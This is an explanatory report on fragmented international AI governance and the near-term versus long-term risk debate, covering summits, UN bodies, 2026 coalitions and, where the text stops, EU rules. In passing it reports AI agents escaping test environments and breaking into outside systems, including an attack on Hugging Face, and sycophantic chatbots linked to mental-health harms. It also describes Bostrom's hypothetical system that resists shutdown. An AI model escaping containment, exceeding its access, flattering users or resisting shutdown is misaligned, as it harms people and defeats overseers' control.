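# Why there is no global consensus on AI regulation, and how short-term and long-term risks compete for attention

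## What would a global consensus on AI regulation be, and what are the two risk agendas?

AI regulation consists of the laws, standards and official guidance that govern how companies and governments build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Most binding rules are national or, in the European Union's case, regional. Internationally, governments have signed many declarations on AI and set up summits, partnerships and expert panels, but no common set of rules applies everywhere. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, describes the international response as fragmented, unevenly representative and overwhelmingly non-binding.

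Governments also disagree about which dangers such rules should address first. One agenda focuses on harms that AI systems already cause or soon will, such as misinformation, biased hiring and lending decisions, and use in war. The other focuses on what more capable systems might do later, above all on loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. These are usually called "near-term" and "long-term" risks, and there is an ongoing dispute over whether focusing on long-term risks distracts from near-term ones.

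### Four things "consensus" can mean

A global consensus on AI can mean any of four things, and states often reach one without the others.

The least demanding form of consensus is agreement on principles. States endorse shared aims, and each government decides what those aims require at home. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948, worked this way and created no legal duties of its own. Lawyers call such unenforceable statements of intent soft law. Soft law can lead to binding law, as it did when human rights treaties followed in later decades. Chesterman credits the growth of human rights norms partly to a conscious decision to begin with commitments that were broad rather than deep. But shared wording can hide disagreement. In 2019, Anna Jobin and colleagues compared 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found apparent agreement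 on a few principles but wide differences over what those principles meant in practice. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, take this result as a warning about superficial consensus.

Agreement on technical standards is narrower and more exact. It means that everyone does a given thing in the same way so that their systems work together. A pilot crossing a border needs the controllers on both sides to use compatible procedures, and no country gains by inventing its own. For this reason, Alter and Raustiala (2018), in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, treat air traffic control as a straightforward coordination problem, and they add that few modern problems are so simple. Coordination is not enough when a problem has many dimensions, a solution leaves some countries better off than others, or governments want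 different things. Some parts of AI policy, such as agreeing on a common format for labelling machine-made images, resemble air traffic control, but deciding who may train the most powerful models does not.

A binding rule creates legal duties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 obliges its parties to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer on a fixed timetable, and Chesterman calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, cite studies that found it also did much more to limit warming gases than the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty written for that purpose. Kyoto was also binding, but its legal form helped little while the largest emitters had no duties under it. It put no obligations on developing countries, and the United States never ratified it, so Keohane and Victor judge its practical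 effect to have been narrow and ultimately symbolic.

Enforcement means that an offender is penalized for breaking the rule. At the World Trade Organization, a state that wins a case can ask for permission to retaliate, usually with tariffs, if the loser will not change its policy. Few areas of international law have anything comparable, and even this system depends on its members' cooperation. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body until, in December 2019, it had too few judges to hear appeals.

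Governments have made the most progress on principles for AI and the least on enforcement. "No global consensus" is therefore a fair description of where they stand on binding rules, but a poor one of where they stand on principles.

### Vetoes and votes

Many international negotiations use the consensus rule, under which a text passes only if no participating state objects. This requires slightly less than unanimous support, because a state that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent. Under majority voting, a text passes once enough states vote for it, even if others object.

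The Arms Trade Treaty, a UN agreement on exports of conventional weapons, went through both procedures within a week. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at the final negotiating conference, which required consensus. Its supporters then took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3. The vote bound no state, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. Russia abstained and did not join. The United States voted in favour and signed the treaty but never ratified it.

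A stronger but rare form of majority rule also binds the states that vote against a decision. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, for example, agreed in advance that a two-thirds vote could tighten the required cuts in chemicals already on the treaty's list.

Neither procedure suits AI very well. Chesterman points out that a few firms in a few jurisdictions control the chokepoints of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The consensus rule lets the governments of those jurisdictions veto a treaty. A majority can adopt one without them, but the treaty then leaves out the states whose companies it most needs to cover.

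### Many institutions, none in charge

States can govern an issue without one comprehensive treaty. Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for overlapping institutions that govern the same issue with none of them in charge. Alter and Raustiala emphasize this lack of hierarchy. Within a country, a court or legislature can usually settle which of two conflicting rules prevails. International bodies have no agreed way to do this, and a state that loses an argument in one body can try to revise or undermine the result in another. Even two bodies with the same members may decide differently if one is staffed by economists and deals mainly with industry, while the other has an environmental mandate and hears from civil society.

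Keohane and Victor place regime complexes in the middle of a range that runs from a single institution with comprehensive, hierarchical rules to a scattered set of bodies with no core and hardly any links. They expect a single institution only where nearly all the most powerful actors want similar things across the whole issue. Elsewhere, governments form clubs and move their business to whichever forum suits them. In their example from climate policy, the George W. Bush administration was criticised for abandoning the Kyoto Protocol and then set up a six-country technology partnership, none of whose members was keeping to strict Kyoto targets. States in a regime complex routinely pursue an issue in the body whose members and mandate favour their position.

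AI fits the description, as *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) finds a variety of new and partly overlapping arrangements. An earlier inventory by Geith and two colleagues listed more than a hundred institutions. Guey and colleagues summarise it as showing no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labour. They then scored fifteen instruments and institutions, and found that bodies that admit members on the basis of shared values lean towards rights and safety, while bodies open to any state are more inclined to put sovereignty and development first. The scores rest on the researchers' own reading of public documents, with no formal check that other coders would agree. Still, the pattern suggests that governments have built these overlapping bodies for different purposes.

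Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* presents this decentralisation as an advantage. It argues that the technology changes too fast and the problems are too varied for one central body, and that attempts to consolidate are premature. Keohane and Victor also valued the flexibility of a regime complex where uncertainty is high, but said its parts must still be coherent, effective and accountable. ENSURED's *Governing in Complexity*, from a European research project on global governance, is less favourable to decentralisation. It finds that overlapping institutions are most robust when they operate within a hierarchy and the major states agree on overarching goals. AI governance has neither a firm hierarchy nor firm agreement on goals, which is why Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) call its regime complex weak, though they still recommend strengthening it as the most realistic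 way forward. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports a similar hope that non-binding agreements now could prepare the ground for firmer ones later. Human rights law did develop that way, but it took decades.

### The two agendas

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Over 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers, who worked on the harms of AI, objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and disregarded damage the industry was already doing. The two sides often speak as if they were discussing different subjects. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner, left Google to talk openly about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of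 a decline from which humanity could not recover). He said in an interview that such concerns were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious".

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, had by then taken the vocabulary of this dispute apart. They collected definitions of "near-term" and "long-term" from the literature and found that the words mix four separate dimensions:

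- Capabilities: whether the concern is with current AI systems or with much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether the effects on society are immediate or lie much further in the future.
- Certainty: whether the problem is well understood or speculative.
- Extremity: whether impacts of every scale count, or especially the very large ones.

Near-term and long-term risks differ by degree, and writers do not always keep them apart. Under one definition that Prunkl and Whittlestone quote, an issue is near-term if society is grappling with it today, and long-term if it will arise only when AI is far more advanced, or will be much greater then. A present problem that will get much worse, such as the loss of privacy, is both.

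The slippage has confused real debates. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni once disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for existential risk by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Two other researchers replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about how important and tractable it is to work on such risks today, a question of priorities that forecasts can't settle.

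They suspect that the main tension is between how certain a risk is and how extreme it could be. Working on the largest possible harms means accepting some speculation, because the well-understood problems are mostly smaller. People's priorities also depend on their moral views, such as whether people alive today, or the worst-off among them, have a stronger claim than future generations, and on how fast they expect AI to progress. In 2015, Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison holds only if advanced AI is far off.

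Four cases show how the dimensions come apart.

| Case | Capabilities | When the impact falls | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Current, narrow | At once for the applicant; over decades if exclusion compounds | High | Modest per decision, large across a labour market |
| Election deepfake | Current | Around the vote; later if people stop trusting recordings | High for the fake, low for its effect on votes | Usually limited, serious in a close election |
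| Autonomous weapon | Current, and advancing | At once on the battlefield; later through arms races | High for its use, low for escalation | From a single death to a war |
| AI agent that escapes a test | Most capable current systems | At once for any system it enters; later through its successors | High for the event, disputed for what it foreshadows | Often small in itself, extreme if a successor cannot be stopped |

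The four cases don't divide into two tidy groups, even if some entries are moved a step in either direction. All four depend on capabilities close to today's, though the escaping agent's are the furthest off. The weapon and the agent are more extreme risks than the hiring tool and the deepfake. The hiring tool is almost alone in the certainty of its harm, because an auditor can compare how it treats similar applicants, whereas nobody can rerun an election without the deepfake. Every case has both an early and a late entry for timing. Prunkl and Whittlestone make this point about algorithmic injustice, arguing that current systems could entrench inequalities for a very long time and that a research community that files bias under "near-term" may never study that. The autonomous weapon is perhaps the hardest to classify. They list it as a standard near-term example, and Chesterman notes that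 many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of such weapons, yet its worst outcome is severe.

### Do the labels mislead?

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" are inaccurate and loaded. Bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, and calling them "near-term" can belittle the people who prioritize them by hinting that they are short-sighted. Difficulties in controlling AI may do significant harm within a decade, if they are not doing so already, and calling them "long-term" flatters the people who focus on them as far-sighted. The authors also object to the common substitutes, "ethics" and "safety". Calling one side "ethics" overlooks that concern for future generations is also an ethical position, and reserving "safety" for human extinction implies that it is not a safety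 failure when police misidentify someone because of a biased system.

Their second complaint is that dividing the debate into two camps leaves out open-source developers, security professionals, investors who want faster development and people in poorer countries, all of whom have views that neither camp represents. The two camps also have more in common than their quarrels suggest, including support for many of the same policies. Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that the camps still differ, and they trace the dispute partly to how likely each side thinks it is that people will build autonomous systems they cannot control. One community expects this to happen eventually if development continues, while the other has treated the risk as negligible for the foreseeable future. Evidence can change this disagreement because it is about facts. The camps also differ in values, over whether to protect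 the greatest number of people or attend first to those who already carry the heaviest burdens, and evidence cannot resolve that difference in the same way.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, challenges a different assumption, that the everyday harms of AI are separate from its possible catastrophes. Most writing on existential risk describes what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, an abrupt, large-scale event typically caused by a superintelligent system. The standard illustration is Bostrom's thought experiment about a system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It seizes resources and prevents people from switching it off, without malice, because both help it make more paperclips. In accumulative risk, smaller disruptions build up and interact, each leaving society less able to absorb the next, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society cannot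 recover.

The two paths differ in mechanism as well as speed. In the decisive case, the disturbance has one source and reaches every part of society, and nothing counteracts it. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems disturb particular clusters of economic, political or military institutions, and the disturbances then amplify one another. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have ruined public debate, surveillance has eroded trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices give attackers a way in. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Weakened markets crash, disinformation hampers the response, riots spread and regional conflicts grow into wars.

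This is a thought experiment with assumed figures. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out by pointing to how tightly connected the modern world is and how fast COVID-19 spread through it. The pandemic showed that a shock can travel everywhere in weeks, but economies and supply chains then largely recovered, and the hypothesis requires a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh responds to another objection, that nobody could track so many interacting harms, by saying that the complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring and simulation. The paper establishes a possible route from the first two rows of the table to the most extreme outcome without superintelligence, but it leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and how probable the whole sequence is.

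The two kinds of risk also call for different kinds of agreement between states. For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh recommends central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development. Accumulative risk calls for many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks building up across a banking system. Kasirzadeh recommends combining the two approaches in tiers. Central control is close to the single comprehensive institution that Keohane and Victor thought unlikely wherever powerful states want different things. The network of sector bodies could grow out of a regime complex, provided its members share information.

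The labels are flawed but hard to avoid, because governments, campaigners and researchers use them when they argue over priorities. Bristow and colleagues also use a pair of labels, the capitalised stereotypes "Ethics" and "Alignment", which they then critique. From here on, near-term risks are harms from AI systems already in use or about to be, such as misinformation, biased decisions and military use. Long-term risks are harms that people expect mainly from more capable future systems, above all loss of control. Neither term refers to a fixed date. An agent that escapes a test this year counts as a long-term risk, because people worry most about what a more capable successor might do.

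## What have governments agreed on, and where do they split?

Governments signed more than a dozen international texts on AI between November 2023 and December 2026. Nearly all are not legally binding. The main exception is a human rights treaty that China did not help draft. The signatories vary from text to text. The United States and China have each signed three of the four declarations from the main series of AI summits, but not the same three.

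### The summits, from "safety" to "impact"

The British government hosted the first summit, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or because people failed to control them. They also listed bias, privacy and fairness as problems, so the declaration covers both short-term and long-term risks, though the summit was mostly about frontier AI. The signatories promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop national policies that might well differ, and to meet again.

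On the second day, a smaller group of governments and leading AI companies, without China, agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. This promise was more demanding but still voluntary. Later that month, government agencies from 18 countries endorsed guidelines for building AI systems securely, again without China, as the Norwegian technology site cw.no noted.

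South Korea and Britain ran the second meeting, the AI Seoul Summit, in May 2024. Its title no longer included "Safety", and the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration that treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as equal aims. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks. Chinese officials attended but did not sign.

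The firmest commitments at Seoul came from companies. Sixteen of them, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit and to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below those levels. But the companies themselves set the levels and judge whether a model has crossed them.

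France hosted the third meeting, the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair. The closing statement was mainly about access to AI, jobs, energy use and sustainability. About 60 governments and organisations signed it, including China, India and the EU. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. US Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government found the statement too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. However, the Norwegian government's *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI* lists Britain with France, Kenya, Chile and others in a separate coalition at the Paris summit, which aims to limit AI's environmental harm.

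More than 80 countries, this time including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the declaration from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI through wider access to computing power, skills and useful applications, and its initiatives were voluntary. At the summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. His government could still sign because the declaration set up no authority over anyone.

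Over the four summits, the number of signatories roughly tripled, while the declarations focused less and less on frontier AI. Bletchley's is still the only declaration that concentrates on the dangers of the most capable models and has both American and Chinese signatures. The hosts may have given up safety to win support, but each host also had its own interests, the guest list grew, and the US government changed in January 2025. It is impossible to tell from the summits alone how much each of these contributed.

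Work on frontier risks also continued outside the declarations. The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has had further editions. Government institutes that test models formed a network in 2024. They have since dropped "safety" from its name, and it is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

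### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened for signature its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Several non-members helped draft it. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025.

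The convention binds only states that ratify it, and it takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. Parties must then ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights throughout their life cycle, assess the systems' risks, and give people a way to challenge decisions that harm them.

These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a party may either apply the same duties or address the risks by other measures, an option that human rights groups criticised as a loophole. The convention excludes national defence (states discuss autonomous weapons in separate talks) and lets parties exempt work that protects national security. Parties report to one another on what they have done, but nobody can penalise a party that fails to comply.

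The one treaty written for AI is binding mainly on governments' own use of the technology. Private companies make the most capable models, and each government decides how far the treaty applies to those companies.

### A panel and a forum at the United Nations

In 2024 the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, still allowed each other's AI proposals to pass at the UN. The General Assembly adopted both by consensus. The American proposal, adopted in March, became the Assembly's first resolution on AI. The Chinese one, adopted in July, was on capacity-building, which means giving countries the computing power, skills and institutions to develop, use and oversee AI. That September member states agreed to set up a scientific panel and a regular discussion forum, and in August 2025 they created both in a single resolution. It also passed by consensus, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue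 as Governance* (2026), a post on an international law blog.

Agreement broke down over who would sit on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved its 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

The Panel, co-chaired by Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, presented its first report in July 2026. The report covers both near-term and long-term risks. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings, which range from economic effects and human rights to security and child safety. The Panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, and that reliable methods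 of control are not keeping up. It also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe mental health harms.

The co-chairs left policy recommendations out of the report because they thought giving advice would politicise the Panel's work as a source of evidence. The UN's climate panel follows a similar rule, which has helped governments with very different policies accept the same science. But the rule has a drawback for AI. The Panel warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it, so governments must decide what to do under uncertainty, which is where they disagree most.

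The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN member states could take part, and according to EJIL: Talk!, there were more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 of them. The discussions covered the opportunities of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September, but governments did not negotiate a joint text.

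In their speeches, governments differed over human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on international human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, a bloc that speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. EJIL: Talk! concludes that a human rights approach divides governments and that access to the technology is a more promising basis for commitments. But leaving human rights out of a short speech is weak evidence of opposition. Japan's statement did not mention them either, and Japan has signed the Council of Europe convention.

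The larger powers approached the Dialogue differently. The EU's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The United States sent a White House adviser, who talked about adoption and economic growth. Later in July, China hosted a conference in Shanghai where 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a separate World AI Cooperation Organization.

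The Dialogue's second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from the Center on International Cooperation at New York University, reports that the co-chairs will have to work towards common understandings on priorities. The basic difficulty, according to the paper, is that having everyone take part makes the Dialogue legitimate but also makes substantial agreement hard. Time is also short. Tanner and colleagues report that the Panel has a three-year remit and that the General Assembly has so far authorised only this one further session of the Dialogue.

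### The Call for Control

At the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 delegations raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). That summer, AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into outside systems, and a brief from the UN Panel had just described one of these cases.

On 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York, Norway's prime minister and Finland's president launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It lists 22 names: the president of the European Commission and 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including two from Finland. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

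The leaders made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

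These requests go further than any of the four summit declarations, but they do not bind even the leaders who made them. The Call does not identify who would make the tests mandatory, and it sets no thresholds. The word "explore" does not commit anyone to creating an institution.

The larger weakness is that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The UN Panel estimated that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, so the signatories were asking for controls on an industry that operates mostly outside their countries. Not every non-signatory opposed the idea, however. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during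 Britain's G20 presidency.

### The Security Council meeting

Two days later, on 23 September, the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. Unlike the General Assembly, which can only recommend that states regulate AI, the Council can bind every UN member if it finds a threat to international peace and none of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, uses its veto.

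France, which held the Security Council's presidency, had to justify discussing AI there. It argued that AI is a matter of international security because it makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the United States and China as responding from opposite positions. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China has wanted more global governance of AI for some time. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

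The Council also heard proposals from scientists and company heads, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting one. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, along with fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and adding ways to verify commitments.

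Clément Delangue spoke for Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and was attacked by an autonomous agent in July. He proposed requiring companies to share the full records of what their agents did. He also warned against fear-based stories about AI and saw the main danger as unequal access to it, with attackers better equipped than defenders and a handful of companies and countries far ahead of all the others. All four speakers wanted better disclosure of incidents, though Delangue rejected much of the language others use to describe the danger.

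### The US-China channel

The United States objected to global governance but was willing to deal with China directly. On 26 September, after a three-day summit in Washington between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. They also scheduled an official dialogue on AI for November. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes the steps as incremental and the one-page Chinese statement as light on details.

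The channel includes the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, which no new multilateral text on the subject has done since Bletchley. But it creates no common safety standard and gives other countries no right to learn what the two governments tell each other. The dialogue is also still only a plan. American and Chinese officials held earlier talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed under the Biden administration.

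### Three coalitions in November

On 9 November France gathered its own signatories for a Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) page lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All but France had already signed the Call for Control, so the Paris Call added only one government to the coalition. The new element was the ten companies that also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers were not on the company list, which remained open.

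The signatories of the Paris Call committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, particularly misuse and loss of control. They agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format so that others can compare them. They also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, though this requires little of a company that operates where those standards are weak. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the agreement lacks teeth.

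Other governments stated the limits of their own promises. On 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore cooperation on computing infrastructure, defence and the testing of advanced AI. Their *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (UK Cabinet Office, 2026) "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law".

The United States has built coalitions around trade and security. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a non-binding initiative to secure the supply of chips, AI and rare earths. By June 2026 the initiative had 24 signatories, including Germany and the EU. Tanner and colleagues report that 34 other countries joined the United States that month in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. The San Francisco Declaration came in November and aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive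 technology. Its signatories are the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both this declaration and the Call for Control. They joined an American security coalition and also asked for an international institution that the American government opposes, so governments are not choosing between two fixed blocs.

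The third coalition formed in Bridgetown, where Barbados hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety that closed on 23 November. At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states for a multilateral framework on AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power.

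The summit's closing text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Like Bletchley, it has "safety" in its title, but it treats access to computing power as part of AI safety. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A country that cannot test a model has to rely on what the developer or a foreign government says about it.

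### The vote in the Second Committee

The consensus procedure that had created the Panel and the Dialogue failed a day or so after Bridgetown. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions and includes every member state, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which summarises the UN's press release, dates the vote to 25 November, but Russian media reported the result while it was still the 24th in New York.

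The draft would endorse the UN as a place for governments to discuss how AI can serve development, leaving military uses aside, and it addresses support for the Panel and the Dialogue. Fifty-seven votes against so mild a text might look like a large bloc opposed to any UN role. The delegations' explanations do not support that reading:

| Delegation | Position | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Proposed the draft | The draft did not create duplicate processes |
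| Cuba | Spoke for developing countries' role | They need a meaningful part in creating AI and in setting its rules |
| Mexico | In favour | Supported the draft, but wanted respect for the existing mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue |
| Zambia | Abstained | No secured resources for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue |
| United States | Objected | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches |
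| Ireland, for the EU | Objected | The draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before substantive talks |
| Britain | Objected | The need for a vote showed that the text had no consensus |
| Canada, with Australia and New Zealand | Objected | Mainly procedural concerns |

According to reports, only the United States objected to how the draft treated the technology. The EU, Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected largely to how Russia had handled the drafting process. Norway, Canada and Australia plainly accept some UN role in AI. Two months before voting against the draft, Norway had helped launch a call for UN members to explore a new AI institution, and Canada and Australia had signed it.

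The procedural objections may also have been partly political, because Russia sponsored the draft and many of the objecting governments oppose Russia over its war in Ukraine. Russia presented the result as a victory over the West. Its deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the draft's supporters wanted a digital future free from the dictates of certain countries and corporations, according to Aleshin (2026), in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*, a report for Russian state media.

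After the committee's vote, the draft goes to the full General Assembly. Even if adopted there, it would not legally require states to regulate AI.

### Incident reporting as common ground

Incident reporting, which means telling an authority or other states about serious AI failures and near misses, recurs across these otherwise rival efforts. It appears in the Call for Control, the Paris Call and the US-China agreement. All four outside speakers at the Security Council asked for some form of it, as did Guterres in Bridgetown, and Tanner and colleagues list incident sharing among the subjects G7 leaders discussed at Évian in June. It suits governments that disagree on regulation, because a country can report an accident without agreeing with others on how to prevent it.

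Governments agree on the idea of reporting AI incidents but have not yet set up a common system. In September, Bengio was still asking for a shared definition of an incident. Governments also differ on who should receive the reports. The American and Chinese governments would inform each other, while the signatories of the Call for Control want reports shared more widely.

Governments also agree on protecting children. G7 leaders promised systems suited to a user's age and coordinated action against AI-generated child abuse material, and the Center on International Cooperation identifies child protection as a recurring theme of the Global Dialogue. The harm is already visible, and no major government defends it.

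The table sets out the main instruments in order of date.

| Instrument | Membership | Legal force | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Soft law | Risks of frontier AI |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU, without China | Soft law | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at launch | Voluntary | Severe risks from frontier models |
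| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Open to European and other states; signatories include the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU | Binding on parties that ratify, once five have done so | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 governments and organisations, without the United States and Britain | Soft law | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
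| UN Panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | Dialogue open to all 193 UN members; Panel of 40 experts | Set up by a UN resolution; no power to make rules | Scientific evidence; discussion of governance |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Soft law | Access and development |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Soft law | Testing and oversight of frontier models |
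| US-China incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | Political agreement | AI-related incidents |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 governments, 10 companies and 4 civil society signatories at launch | Soft law | Evaluation and risk management of frontier models |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | United States and 9 other countries | Political declaration | Unauthorised transfer and misuse of technology |
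| Bridgetown Call to Action, November 2026 | Issued by a summit that Barbados hosted | Soft law | Safety and AI capacity in the Global South |
| Second Committee draft, November 2026 | 79 in favour, 57 against, 47 abstentions | Non-binding; goes to the full General Assembly | The UN's role in AI for development |

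## How do the rules of the European Union, the United States and China differ?

A company that sells one AI product around the world has to comply with each government's rules separately. Suppose that in December 2026 a large American company releases a general-purpose chatbot in the EU, the United States and China. The chatbot runs on the company's own frontier model, which took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A bank with offices in all three places then uses it to rank job applicants. In reality, the leading American chatbots are not officially available in China.

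### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts an AI system or model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Most of its rules depend on what people use the AI for. The Council of the EU describes four tiers of risk:

- Unacceptable risk: social scoring, some facial recognition and "nudifier" apps that undress people in photos. The Act bans these.
- High risk: uses such as recruitment, lending and transport, which carry the heaviest duties.
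- Limited risk: chatbots and systems that generate content, which carry duties of transparency.
- Minimal risk: video games and spam filters, which the Act leaves alone.

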